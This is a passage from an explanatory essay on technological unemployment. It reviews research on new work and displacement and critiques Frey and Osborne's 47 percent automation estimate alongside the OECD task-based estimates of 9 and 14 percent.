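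More fundamentally, Bessen notes, higher demand for a product creates demand for workers only while at least one essential step in producing it requires a person.

### New kinds of work

New work matters most to the argument because it could keep replacing the tasks lost to automation. Until recently, economists had little direct evidence of how much new work there was. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured it in *New Frontiers* using an index that the US Census Bureau keeps for its own staff.

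People filling in the census describe their jobs in their own words. Staff look up each description in an index of roughly 30,000 job titles and assign it to one of several hundred broad occupations. When they repeatedly see a title that doesn't fit, managers decide whether to add it. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018, removing new titles that were only rewordings of existing ones. The additions include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counsellor in 1970, wind turbine technician in 2010 and drama therapist in 2018.

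"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

These figures are approximate, because the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. If 30 percent of the titles within a broad occupation are new, the method assumes that 30 percent of its workers hold them. A check against the full 1940 census found that occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but less than proportionally. A new title also need not mean a new activity. Sommelier entered the index in 2010, although restaurants had employed sommeliers long before. The 60 percent does show that the mix of work has changed enormously, and that a list of the jobs available in 1940 would have missed a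 great many of the later ones. It does not mean that most Americans would be jobless if innovation had stopped in 1940.

To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed, and as augmentation if it resembled the job titles, which indicate what an occupation produces. A patent could count as both. Augmentation here means an innovation that makes an occupation's output better or more varied. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for a method of strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for beauty workers.

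Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new job titles and more employment. Automation patents did not predict new titles, and occupations exposed to them lost employment. Because growing occupations might attract more inventors, Autor and colleagues also used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and found the same pattern. Automation therefore doesn't seem to create replacement work in the occupations it affects. Replacement work depends on other inventions or on growing demand for what an occupation provides.

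The benefits have also become more uneven. Between 1940 and 1980, much new work appeared in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980 it has appeared mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. For workers without a college education, low-paid personal and health services have replaced most of the lost middle-paid opportunities. Over the same period, the job-destroying effect of automation patents seems to have grown stronger, while the job-creating effect of augmentation has not. Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too imprecise to settle this.

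### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Pascual Restrepo put these mechanisms into a single model. In it, firms produce output by completing many tasks, each of which they assign to people or machines. Labour demand is the total amount firms pay for labour, or output Y multiplied by labour's share of income s:

$$\text{labour demand}=s\times Y$$

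Automation has two opposing effects on labour demand. The displacement effect reduces labour's share of output, because machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect increases output, because firms adopt machines that lower their costs, and this raises demand for people in the remaining tasks. Labour demand falls when the displacement effect is larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, add a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks where people have the advantage raise labour's share. In their model, this always increases labour demand.

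Suppose there are 100 tasks, each taking 1 percent of spending, and people do 80 of them. A machine then takes over one more. Labour's share falls from 80 to 79 percent, which on its own reduces labour demand by 1.25 percent. What happens next depends on how much cheaper the machine is:

| Machine's cost compared with people's | Change in output | Change in labour demand |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | +0.1 percent | −1.15 percent |
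| 20 percent | +1.6 percent | +0.35 percent |

The break-even point is a cost of about 28 percent. The machine that saves only a tenth is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so" technology. It is just good enough for firms to adopt, so it displaces as many workers as a much more productive machine would, but it barely raises productivity and therefore creates little demand for labour elsewhere. On this view, automation is worse for workers when it raises productivity only slightly than when it raises it a lot, as long as there are still tasks that only people do well.

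Acemoglu and Restrepo then used data on US industries to estimate both effects. After adjusting for changes in the relative cost of labour and capital, they treated a fall in an industry's labour share as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. From 1947 to 1987 the two almost cancelled out, with displacement reducing labour demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raising it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement accelerated to 0.70 percent a year, especially in manufacturing, and reinstatement slowed to 0.35 percent. The difference adds up to a loss of about 10 percent over the thirty years. Productivity growth also slowed and offset less of this loss, though labour demand still grew.

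The method may overstate how much work machines displaced, because an industry's labour share can also fall when its firms gain the power to charge higher prices. Still, the decomposition is hard to reconcile with the view that reabsorption happens automatically. New tasks kept pace with automation for forty years and then fell behind, well before generative AI.

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, used the same model in September 2026 to argue that AI is probably creating as many tasks as it takes over, or slightly more. He cites a Census Bureau survey in which 10 percent of firms using AI said it had performed a task an employee used to do, while 11 percent said it had introduced a task no one had been doing. But these are shares of firms, not jobs, and the AI may do the new task itself, which would not create work for anyone.

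Smith also cites *The Economist*'s estimate that AI has created around a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023. Many of the new jobs are in building and equipping data centres, and some will presumably disappear when construction slows. Others are in newer kinds of work, such as labelling data or adapting AI models for particular customers. Brookings points out that research on AI's effects could easily miss these newer jobs because it mostly follows existing occupations.

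Some who accept that reinstatement worked in the past don't expect it to continue. RethinkX's *Myth* (2026) predicts that AI and humanoid robots will mostly help existing workers and meet unmet demand for perhaps a decade, but that the old pattern will then end. Smith bets that people will always have work keeping AI agents on track. Historical data can't settle this disagreement, because machines in the past could do only some of the new tasks.

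### How long reabsorption takes

Even when the economy creates enough new work, displaced workers may not live to benefit much from it. British factories wiped out most handloom weaving quite quickly after 1815. Factory wages rose while the incomes of people working at home fell, and Mokyr and colleagues describe the transition as largely "a one-generation affair". The weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators, but this did little to help a weaver who was already fifty. By many estimates, workers' wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity gains.

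Berger expects something similar from AI, with irregular bursts of change spread over years and probably decades. He is "reasonably confident" that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 and longer lasting. But he expects costly moves between jobs and falling wages for many affected workers. Someone who spends several years looking for a new occupation is structurally unemployed even if the total number of jobs never falls, so Berger's forecast is compatible with a milder form of the transitional case for technological unemployment.

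## How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 percent, and the objections to their method

Frey and Osborne knew of no earlier study that had estimated how many existing jobs the latest machine learning and robotics could do. To produce their estimate, they and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether machines could do all of the work in each of 70 occupations. They described every occupation by nine scores for abilities that machines lacked. They then trained a statistical model to relate the scores to the 70 judgements, and used it to give 702 occupations a probability of automation. Finally, they added up the jobs in occupations with a probability of at least 0.7, which came to 47 percent of US employment.

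Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019) counted more than 4,100 citations of the study by August 2019 and then examined each step of its method. Researchers still use the study's scores. For example, Broady, Dunson and Barr's *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026) uses them to assess what happened to US occupations between 2019 and 2024.

### Labelling 70 occupations by hand

Frey and Osborne based their judgements on a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department, but they do not report how many people took part. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016) gives a figure of 70 experts, which others have repeated, but this may be a mix-up with the number of occupations.

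The group read the O\*NET description of each occupation and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform its tasks, "conditional on the availability of big data". They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do every task in it, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. The 37 that received a 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and loan officers, and the 33 that received a 0 included surgeons, clergy, plumbers, waiters and economists.

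The group also allowed for simplifying the work, since a machine doesn't have to do a job the way a person does. Kiva Systems, a robotics firm that Amazon bought in 2012, stuck bar codes on warehouse floors to avoid the hard problem of teaching robots to find their way around.

The labels mostly follow the 2003 distinction between routine and non-routine work. Coelli and Borland sorted the 70 occupations into 20 routine and 50 non-routine ones, and found that 19 of the routine occupations and 18 of the non-routine ones are labelled 1, meaning automatable. Anything the study adds to the older approach therefore depends heavily on those 18 non-routine occupations, and some of their labels are hard to defend.

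Accountants and auditors are the clearest case. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for them, including interviewing workers, conferring with company officials about financial and regulatory matters, and checking whether employees understand the organization's objectives. An occupation deserved a 1 only if machines could do all of its tasks. Coelli and Borland find it difficult to see how the group could have agreed that accountants met this standard, and suspect that machine-learning researchers knew little about what accountants do. A wrong label can also distort the scores of similar occupations, because the model uses it as an example when scoring them.

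The condition about big data is also a problem because much skilled work consists of getting the data. A claims adjuster, whose occupation also received a 1, has to find out what happened before deciding what to pay. Coelli and Borland found that 12 of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations with a 1 have average or above-average scores for the importance and level of "getting information". The condition is reasonable for meter readers, because a sensor can send in the reading, but for claims adjusters it assumes that a good part of the job has already been done.

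Coelli and Borland also suspect that technologists overrate what their technology will do, much as surgeons tend to overrate their operations. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh 2017) provides some evidence on this. Early in 2017, Walsh asked three larger groups which of the same 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The non-experts were readers of the news site The Conversation.

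| Group | Respondents | Average number of occupations marked at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 |
| Frey and Osborne's group | not reported | 37 |

The experts marked six to eight fewer occupations as automatable than the Oxford group had, which suggests that the group marked somewhat too many. The experts were also more cautious than the non-experts, so working in AI or robotics does not seem to make people exaggerate more than the reading public does. The non-experts may not have been an independent check on the Oxford labels, because they reached the survey through an article that discussed Frey and Osborne's study.

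Individual experts disagreed a great deal. The standard deviation in both expert groups was more than ten occupations, so it was not unusual for a robotics expert to mark as few as 19 occupations as at risk, or as many as 39. A small workshop could easily have produced a rather different set of labels. Walsh did not calculate how the experts' labels would affect the 47 percent estimate. Even the robotics experts put about 41 percent of the 70 occupations at risk, compared with 53 percent in the original study.

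The later respondents expected human-level AI, the fewer occupations they marked as automatable. In both fields, the median expert thought it had an even chance of arriving by the 2060s. If those dates were too late, the experts probably marked too few occupations.

Many researchers now ask a language model, instead of experts, to rate how exposed each occupation is, but this doesn't remove the problem. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes a working paper by the economist Michelle Yin and co-authors, who found that the same occupation can look highly vulnerable when one model rates it and much less so when another does.

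### Nine measures of three obstacles

Frey and Osborne combined hand labels with standard O\*NET scores because each method has drawbacks on its own. Judging all 702 occupations by hand would have been hard for others to replicate. Earlier researchers had relied only on O\*NET scores to find out which jobs could move abroad, and their rankings put judges among the easiest to move and telephone operators among the hardest.

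To choose the scores, they asked what still stopped engineers. They argued that, with enough data, it was already largely possible to automate any task that did not run into one of three engineering bottlenecks:

- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots struggled to identify and handle irregular objects in cluttered places such as homes, and to recover after dropping something.
- **Creative intelligence.** Computers could easily produce something new, but nobody could specify what makes a new thing valuable precisely enough to write it into a program.
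- **Social intelligence.** Computers could not reliably recognize emotions in real time, and lacked the common sense that people bring to a conversation.

They picked nine O\*NET variables to represent these obstacles. The table gives the average of each variable among occupations at low, medium and high risk. Higher values mean that the work requires more of the ability or, for cramped work space, that workers must get into awkward positions more often.

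| Bottleneck | Variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
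| | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

O\*NET lists 246 job characteristics, and Coelli and Borland complain that Frey and Osborne don't justify their choice of nine in detail. Writing, design or complex problem-solving might have represented creativity equally well.

The table shows a bigger problem. Variables that protect a job from automation should be lower in high-risk occupations than in low-risk ones. The creative and social variables are lower, but the three physical variables are higher. Coelli and Borland confirmed this with regressions in which the three physical variables were unrelated to the hand labels but rose with the predicted probability of automation. They conclude that the scores contradict Frey and Osborne's own account of what is hard to automate.

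This may be less damaging than it looks. Occupations that demand dexterity, such as operating machines or laying roofs, tend to demand little originality or persuasion, and that alone could give them high scores. A fair test of any one variable would compare occupations that are alike on the other eight. Coelli and Borland's regression of the 70 labels on all nine variables does roughly that. In it, manual dexterity and cramped work space make a label of 1 less likely, while finger dexterity and, oddly, negotiation make it more likely. With nine overlapping variables and only 70 observations, none of these results deserves much confidence on its own, but they suggest that the people who labeled the occupations treated some physical difficulty as an obstacle.

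The model still gave physical difficulty too little weight to protect most manual jobs. A true bottleneck should be enough on its own to prevent automation. A robot that can't keep its balance on a steep roof can't replace a roofer, however little originality roofing requires. Yet the model gives roofers a 0.90 probability of automation. Coelli and Borland doubt that it is flexible enough to let one obstacle rule out automation. Frey and Osborne defend the high scores in construction by pointing to prefabrication, which moves building work into factories, where robots perform better. This is a good argument for new houses, but it applies less well to repairs.

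### From 70 labels to 702 scores

The statistical model is a Gaussian process classifier. It treats each occupation as a point in a nine-dimensional space, with one dimension for each variable, and assumes that occupations close together are similarly automatable. To score a new occupation, it gives the most weight to the labelled occupations nearby. If none are nearby, the score moves towards 0.5, which reflects a lack of evidence either way.

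The model first calculates a value f for the occupation, which can be any positive or negative number, and then converts it into a probability:

$$P(\text{automatable})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

An f of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, an f of 2 to 0.88 and an f of 4 to 0.98. Since f is uncertain, the model averages over its likely values. Unlike a simple regression, the model can capture nonlinear relationships. For instance, negotiation might matter only in occupations that also require a good deal of originality.

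To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 labelled occupations, had it score the other half, and compared the results with the hidden labels. They repeated this a hundred times, and the average area under the curve was 0.894. This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A simple linear model scored 0.827.

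A score of 0.894 is good, and Frey and Osborne fairly conclude from it that their judgements were systematically related to the nine variables. The score does not show that the judgements were right, because the test compares the model's predictions only with other labels from the same group. If the group had reversed all 70 labels, giving surgeons a 1 and cashiers a 0, for example, the model would have learned the reversed pattern just as well and received the same score.

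The test is also easier than the task they used the model for. All the hidden labels came from occupations the group felt confident about. The other 632 presumably include most of the hard cases, and the model might agree with the experts less often on those.

Frey and Osborne treated each label as a noisy measurement of a truth that nobody can know until someone automates the occupation. After the test, they trained the model on all 70 labels and used it to score all 702 occupations, including the labelled ones so that likely mistakes could be corrected. Six scores fell on the opposite side of 0.5 from the label. Surveyors and judicial law clerks, labelled automatable, scored 0.38 and 0.41. Transport managers, housekeepers, hunters and trappers, and waiters were labelled not automatable but scored above 0.5, including a score of 0.94 for waiters.

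In *Automation and the future of work*, a reply to critics, Osborne and Frey (2018) say that the 2016 opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, proved the model right about waiters and the experts wrong. One such chain shows that a restaurant can do without waiters if its customers accept a different kind of service. It is weak evidence that machines could do everything waiters do, which was the original question.

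### High and low scores

The scores run from 0.003 to 0.99 with an average of 0.5, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares them with other measures of exposure. Some of the best-known occupations scored as follows:

| High risk | | Medium risk | | Low risk | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | Delivery drivers | 0.69 | Lawyers | 0.035 |
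| Bank tellers | 0.98 | Janitors | 0.66 | Chief executives | 0.015 |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | Customer service representatives | 0.55 | Registered nurses | 0.009 |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | Computer programmers | 0.48 | Primary school teachers | 0.004 |
| Retail salespeople | 0.92 | Actors | 0.37 | Physicians and surgeons | 0.004 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | Plumbers | 0.35 | Recreational therapists | 0.003 |

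Most workers in transport, office support and factory production were at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne were more surprised that many service, sales and construction jobs were too. They explain that cashiers and telemarketers deal with people all day but need little social intelligence to do so. Repair work was mostly at medium risk, and management, education, health care, engineering and the arts were mostly at low risk. Lawyers were also at low risk, but paralegals had a 0.94 probability of automation. Frey and Osborne took this to mean that computers would do legal research and make lawyers more productive.

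Risk fell steeply as wages rose and as the share of workers with a degree rose. Frey and Osborne thought this marked a break with the recent past, when computers had mainly replaced people in middle-paid jobs while high-paid and low-paid work grew. They expected the next wave of automation to hit low-paid workers hardest. But this result follows partly from their choice of variables. Well-paid graduates tend to use originality, negotiation and persuasion in their jobs, so a model in which these abilities lower the risk will almost inevitably give well-paid graduates a low risk.

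Some closely related occupations have very different scores. Hairdressers score 0.11 and barbers 0.80. Human resources managers score 0.006 and compensation and benefits managers 0.96. It is hard to tell what went wrong in these cases because the model produces one number from nine variables and doesn't identify the tasks a machine would do.

Brandes and Wattenhofer, two computer scientists in Zurich, called the results opaque and tried to trace them back to tasks. They looked for a set of task probabilities that would add up to each occupation's score while giving similar tasks similar probabilities. They could not always do this without contradictions. Computer programmers and application developers share many tasks, but their scores are 0.48 and 0.04, so nearly identical tasks had to receive opposite values.

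Brandes and Wattenhofer then left out one occupation at a time and estimated its score from related tasks in other occupations. For compensation and benefits managers, the result was 9 percent, compared with Frey and Osborne's 96. For supervisors of production workers, it was 83 percent instead of 1.6, and Brandes and Wattenhofer thought the true figure lay somewhere in between. For more than half of the occupations, the new estimate was within 20 points of the old one. The errors showed no clear tendency to be too high or too low, so individual scores can be badly wrong without necessarily distorting the total. However, this exercise can't show whether the scores are too high overall, because it estimates each one from Frey and Osborne's other scores.

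### Why the total depends on the 0.7 line

Frey and Osborne called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. About 47 percent of US workers were in the high-risk group, 19 percent in the medium group and 33 percent in the low-risk group. The 702 occupations covered 138 million jobs in 2010, so the high-risk group held about 65 million.

The 47 percent is the share of workers in occupations with an estimated probability of automation of 0.7 or more. It includes all tyre repairers, at 0.70, but no delivery drivers, at 0.69. This differs from the expected share of jobs that are automatable. If an economy had two occupations of equal size with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65, half of its workers would be at high risk, but the expected share in automatable occupations would be 70 percent.

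Frey and Osborne do not explain why they set the high-risk threshold at 0.7. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at high risk using other thresholds, and with a simple logit model, the standard regression for yes/no outcomes. Their figure at 0.7 is slightly higher than the original.

| Threshold | Workers above it, original scores | Workers above it, simple logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2 percent | 57.5 percent |
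| 0.6 | 59.7 percent | 55.7 percent |
| 0.7 | 48.2 percent | 53.9 percent |
| 0.8 | 42.6 percent | 49.3 percent |
| 0.9 | 31.2 percent | 37.6 percent |
| 0.95 | 16.7 percent | 30.5 percent |

Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but the total halves as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the 47 percent estimate needed a wide margin of error, which it never had. However, the simple model gives a higher total than the more elaborate one at a threshold of 0.7, so the elaborate model did not inflate the estimate.

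The scores cluster near 0 and 1, and fewer fall in between. Frey and Osborne read this as a forecast of two waves of automation. The first would replace workers in high-scoring occupations, and then progress would slow on a "technological plateau" until engineers overcame the remaining bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland think the clustering is much more likely to be an artefact of the method. The labels were all 0 or 1, split almost evenly, and a model of this type tends to produce scores near 0 and 1 when it learns from such labels.

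Osborne and Frey reply that the humps reflect the model's confidence, and that its success in predicting hidden labels justifies this confidence. This reasonably defends the model as a way to predict which label the group would have given. But the group skipped the occupations it was unsure about, so the model's training data included no borderline cases. The model's confidence about a label is also not evidence that technological progress will pause.

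An Austrian study gives an idea of how much this affects the total. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, surveyed 21 machine-learning experts and 14 people from Austrian companies about the country's 100 most common occupations. They asked whether technology would replace the typical tasks of each occupation to a significant degree within ten years, which is a lower bar than full automation.

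They then used the same answers in two ways. In the yes/no version, they kept only the 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed, and labelled each 1 or 0. In the fractional version, they used the share of experts who had said yes. For example, 79 percent said yes for lorry drivers, so that occupation was labelled 1 in the yes/no version and 0.79 in the fractional version. Accountants, at 63 percent, were excluded from the yes/no version and labelled 0.63 in the fractional version, below the high-risk line. In both versions, they then estimated a score for each worker from what workers had reported in the PIAAC survey.

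Switching from yes/no labels to fractional ones cut the estimated share of Austrian workers at high risk from 45 percent (46 percent with a second model of the same kind) to 12 percent. The ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed, but the fractional scores clustered around the middle, and few exceeded 0.7. Only 18 of the 100 labelled occupations had a share of yes answers that high.

We cannot conclude that 12 percent is the right answer. If 63 percent of experts say yes, that measures how far they agree, not the probability of automation. Stephany and Lorenz also found that the yes/no model fitted their data better. Still, much of the difference between the high and low estimates came from how they coded the experts' doubts. Frey and Osborne used yes/no labels and left out doubtful occupations. They do not report how individual members of the group voted, so nobody can redo their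 calculation with fractional labels.

The survey also casts doubt on the story about the waiters. Only 18 percent of the Austrian experts thought technology would replace a significant part of their work within ten years.

### What the 47 percent was meant to measure

Frey and Osborne limited their claim. They did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, specify a number of years, or try to forecast wages, the price of machines, regulation or public resistance. They looked only at the substitution effect, the replacement of people by machines, in the jobs that existed in 2010, and left out any jobs that lower prices, higher incomes or new kinds of work might create. They also warned that technological forecasts often fail, and cited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

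Given these limits, the 47 percent figure covers only the first premise of the case for technological unemployment, that machines take over tasks people used to do. It is not an estimate of technological unemployment itself. Frey and Osborne expected low-skilled workers to move into work that requires creative and social intelligence, as long as they could acquire the skills.

Elsewhere in the paper, Frey and Osborne go further. They write that high-probability occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and describe jobs at risk as ones that could be automated within perhaps a decade or two. In the introduction, they say they will argue that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated". They also suggest reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", in which the occupations with the highest scores are automated first. A journalist who reported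 that half of American jobs might disappear by the 2030s was exaggerating, but these passages gave some support to that reading.

Frey and Osborne's timeline does not follow from their method. The group considered equipment that already existed and gave no dates. A score measures how closely an occupation resembles those the group considered automatable. Telemarketers score 0.99 and truck drivers 0.79, but this is no reason to expect telemarketers to lose their jobs first. The order could depend just as well on the price of self-driving trucks or a change in the law.

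In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey say that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and had only shown how large the scope for automation was. They argue that someone assessing the new machines of 1900, before most farm jobs disappeared, would probably have arrived at a similar figure, and that it would not have meant mass unemployment. The comparison is their best answer to people who find 47 percent absurdly high. It also makes the number much less alarming, because farm employment took most of a century to shrink, and replacing workers over several generations poses a different problem from replacing them in a decade or two.

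Two years later, Frey told the New Statesman that the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", comparing it with rivals such as an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey, which he dismissed as a black box. Although he now called it a prediction, he still distinguished between jobs at risk and jobs that will actually be automated.

Frey and Osborne were open about their method. They published the scores for all 702 occupations and marked the 70 they had labelled by hand, so anyone can look up an occupation, such as barbers, or recalculate the total with a different threshold. They also admitted that their scores ignore differences between workers in the same occupation, and several of the researchers who reused their labels began by trying to correct this.

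## Why task-based estimates fell to 9 and 14 percent

Frey and Osborne gave every bookkeeping clerk in the United States the same probability of automation, 0.98, whether the clerk spent the day entering invoices or talking to clients. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) argued that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people in the same occupation often do different tasks. It estimated a separate risk for each worker, largely from the tasks the worker reported, and put 9 percent of US jobs at high risk, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. Another task-based study for the OECD, in 2018, put 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries at high risk.

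All three estimates start from the same 70 hand-labelled occupations. They differ mainly because they use different methods to get from those labels to a total share of jobs at risk, and disagreement about what machines can do explains very little of the difference.

### Bookkeepers and shop assistants

The task objection combines two claims. An occupation may include tasks that machines can't do, in which case its score is too high for everyone in it. Workers in the same occupation may also differ in how easy they are to replace.

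Arntz and colleagues illustrate the objection with figures from the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, a US survey with finer occupational codes than PIAAC:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | Workers who have neither group work nor face-to-face contact |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 98 percent | 24 percent |
| Retail salespeople | 92 percent | 4 percent |

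An essay from the think tank Policy Network suggests that the estimates are lower because workers specialize in different niches that machines can't fill. The retail figure illustrates this poorly, because working with other people is common to 96 percent of salespeople. At most, it shows that the estimate of 0.92 is too high for the occupation as a whole.

Even that follows only if contact with people is hard to automate, which Frey and Osborne denied in the case of cashiers. Online shops also sell goods without face-to-face contact, so a task that salespeople now do in person may not have to be done that way. The examples show that these jobs involve more than the scores suggest, but not how much lower the scores should be.

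### From 702 scores to 9 percent

To estimate the risk for individual workers, Arntz and colleagues needed to link Frey and Osborne's scores to the people in the PIAAC survey. But the PIAAC data they used identify only broad occupational groups, each of which covers many of the 702 occupations. When occupations in the same group have different scores, workers' codes don't show which score applies to them.

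They dealt with this in five steps:

1. They copied each US worker's record once for every score the worker might have, and gave the copies equal weights that added up to 1.
2. They ran a regression of the scores on workers' tasks and characteristics. The tasks included selling, presenting, solving complex problems and using one's hands, each measured as a share of working time. The characteristics included sex, age, education, income, test results and the size of the employer.
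3. They used the regression to predict a single score for each worker.
4. They gave more weight to the copies whose original score was close to the prediction, ran the regression again, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing.
5. They counted the workers whose final predicted score was at least 0.7.

The reweighting in step 4 is meant to work out which occupation each worker is likely to be in. If y<sub>ij</sub> is the score on copy j of worker i's record and ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the predicted score, the new weight is

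$$w_{ij}=\frac{f(\hat y_i-y_{ij})}{\sum_k f(\hat y_i-y_{ik})}$$

where f is the standard normal density, the usual bell curve. Suppose a worker's two possible scores are 0.95 and 0.10, and the regression predicts 0.80. The weights should shift strongly towards 0.95. But a standard bell curve is very wide compared with a scale that runs from 0 to 1, and if the formula is applied to scores on that scale, the weights move only from 50–50 to 56–44. The worker would still count almost as much as evidence about the low-scoring occupation as about the high-scoring one.

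The resulting scores lie much closer to the middle than Frey and Osborne's. Only 9 percent of US workers have scores of at least 70 percent, but the average score is 38 percent and the median is 35 percent. If these scores are probabilities, the expected share of automatable jobs is the average, 38 percent. The 9 percent figure means that few jobs are rated very likely to be automatable, not that the other 91 percent are rated safe.

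The regression also only partly supports the bookkeeper and salesperson examples. Workers who spend more time influencing people, presenting or training others have lower predicted scores, as the objection implies. But workers who spend more time selling have higher predicted scores, and time spent cooperating with others makes hardly any difference.

More fundamentally, the data don't show which bookkeepers are easier to replace. Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a single score, so the regression can pick up only differences between workers in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. Arntz and colleagues then apply the same relationship to people within an occupation. If occupations that involve more presentations tend to have lower scores, a bookkeeper who gives presentations receives a lower score than a colleague who doesn't. The assumption that the relationship also holds within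 an occupation is plausible, but the study can't test it.

### 14 percent across 32 countries

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, tried to stay closer to Frey and Osborne's method. They used the 70 labels instead of the 702 scores, and looked in PIAAC for tasks that resembled the engineering bottlenecks. They fitted their model to the Canadian part of the survey, which has detailed occupational codes and the largest sample, so they could identify the workers in the labelled occupations.

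Nedelkoska and Quintini gave each of these workers their occupation's label, then used a logit model to estimate how the labels varied with the tasks workers reported. They applied the fitted model to workers in all 32 countries and again counted those with a probability above 0.7.

The three estimates differ in several ways at once:

| | 47 percent | 9 percent | 14 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that receives a score | Occupation | Worker | Worker |
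| Source of information on automatability | 70 labels | 702 scores derived from the labels | The labels |
| Occupational codes used to fit the model | Detailed | Broad | Detailed |
| Sex, education and income in the model | No | Yes | No |
| Place | United States | United States | 32 countries |

According to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018), the 14 percent came to over 66 million workers. A further 32 percent of jobs had an automation risk between 50 and 70 percent, so 46 percent were more likely than not to be automatable. The median job had a risk of 48 percent.

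Much of the gap between Frey and Osborne's estimate and the OECD study's depends on the threshold for counting workers as at risk. With a threshold of 0.5, Frey and Osborne's scores put 64 percent of US workers at risk, compared with 46 percent in the OECD study. With a threshold of 0.7, the figures are 47 and 14 percent. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different countries.

In the slide presentation *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, Quintini (2019) warned that the results had a "potential over-estimate at low end", presumably meaning low-skilled jobs, so even 14 percent could be too high for some workers. To check the rest of the method, Temizel (2020) rebuilt the model in *Who is at risk of automation?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, and looked for the country whose data fitted it best instead of choosing the largest sample. The thesis also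 estimated about 14 percent for 33 countries, and 10 percent for the United States.

### Frey and Osborne's objections

In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey accepted that individual data had merits, but they called both lower estimates "extremely low" and criticized the methods behind them.

#### Sex, education and income

Osborne and Frey point out that the 9 percent study gives a lower risk to a female taxi driver with a PhD than to a man who has driven a taxi for decades, though a self-driving car would replace either of them. In their view, the study treats a result as a cause: people in automatable jobs tend to earn less and have less education, but a worker's degree doesn't make the job harder for a machine.

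The regression results partly support this. Assuming the usual logit form for this kind of regression and holding everything else constant, a predicted score of 0.70 would fall to 0.69 for a woman instead of a man, and to 0.59 for someone with a university degree instead of only basic schooling. It would fall to 0.67 for someone whose share of time spent influencing people is one standard deviation above the average. Sex therefore hardly matters, but a degree can matter more than a considerable difference in what someone does at work.

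Arntz and colleagues could reply that education and income stand in for tasks the survey misses. A highly paid accountant probably does more difficult work than a badly paid one, even if both report the same tasks. This defence is reasonable for accountants, but it fails for workers whose education has little to do with their job, such as a taxi driver with a PhD.

Personal characteristics do not seem to explain much of the fall from 47 percent. The OECD model leaves them out, and Temizel's version of it still puts only 10 percent of US workers at high risk, almost the same as the 9 percent from the model that includes them. If these characteristics were the main reason for the low figure, removing them should have raised it by more than a point, although other differences between the models might have offset the effect.

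#### Whether workers in one occupation differ

Osborne and Frey doubt that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to matter. They say a taxi driver or cashier does essentially the same job everywhere, and they complain that the OECD study published no figures on how risk varied within each occupation.

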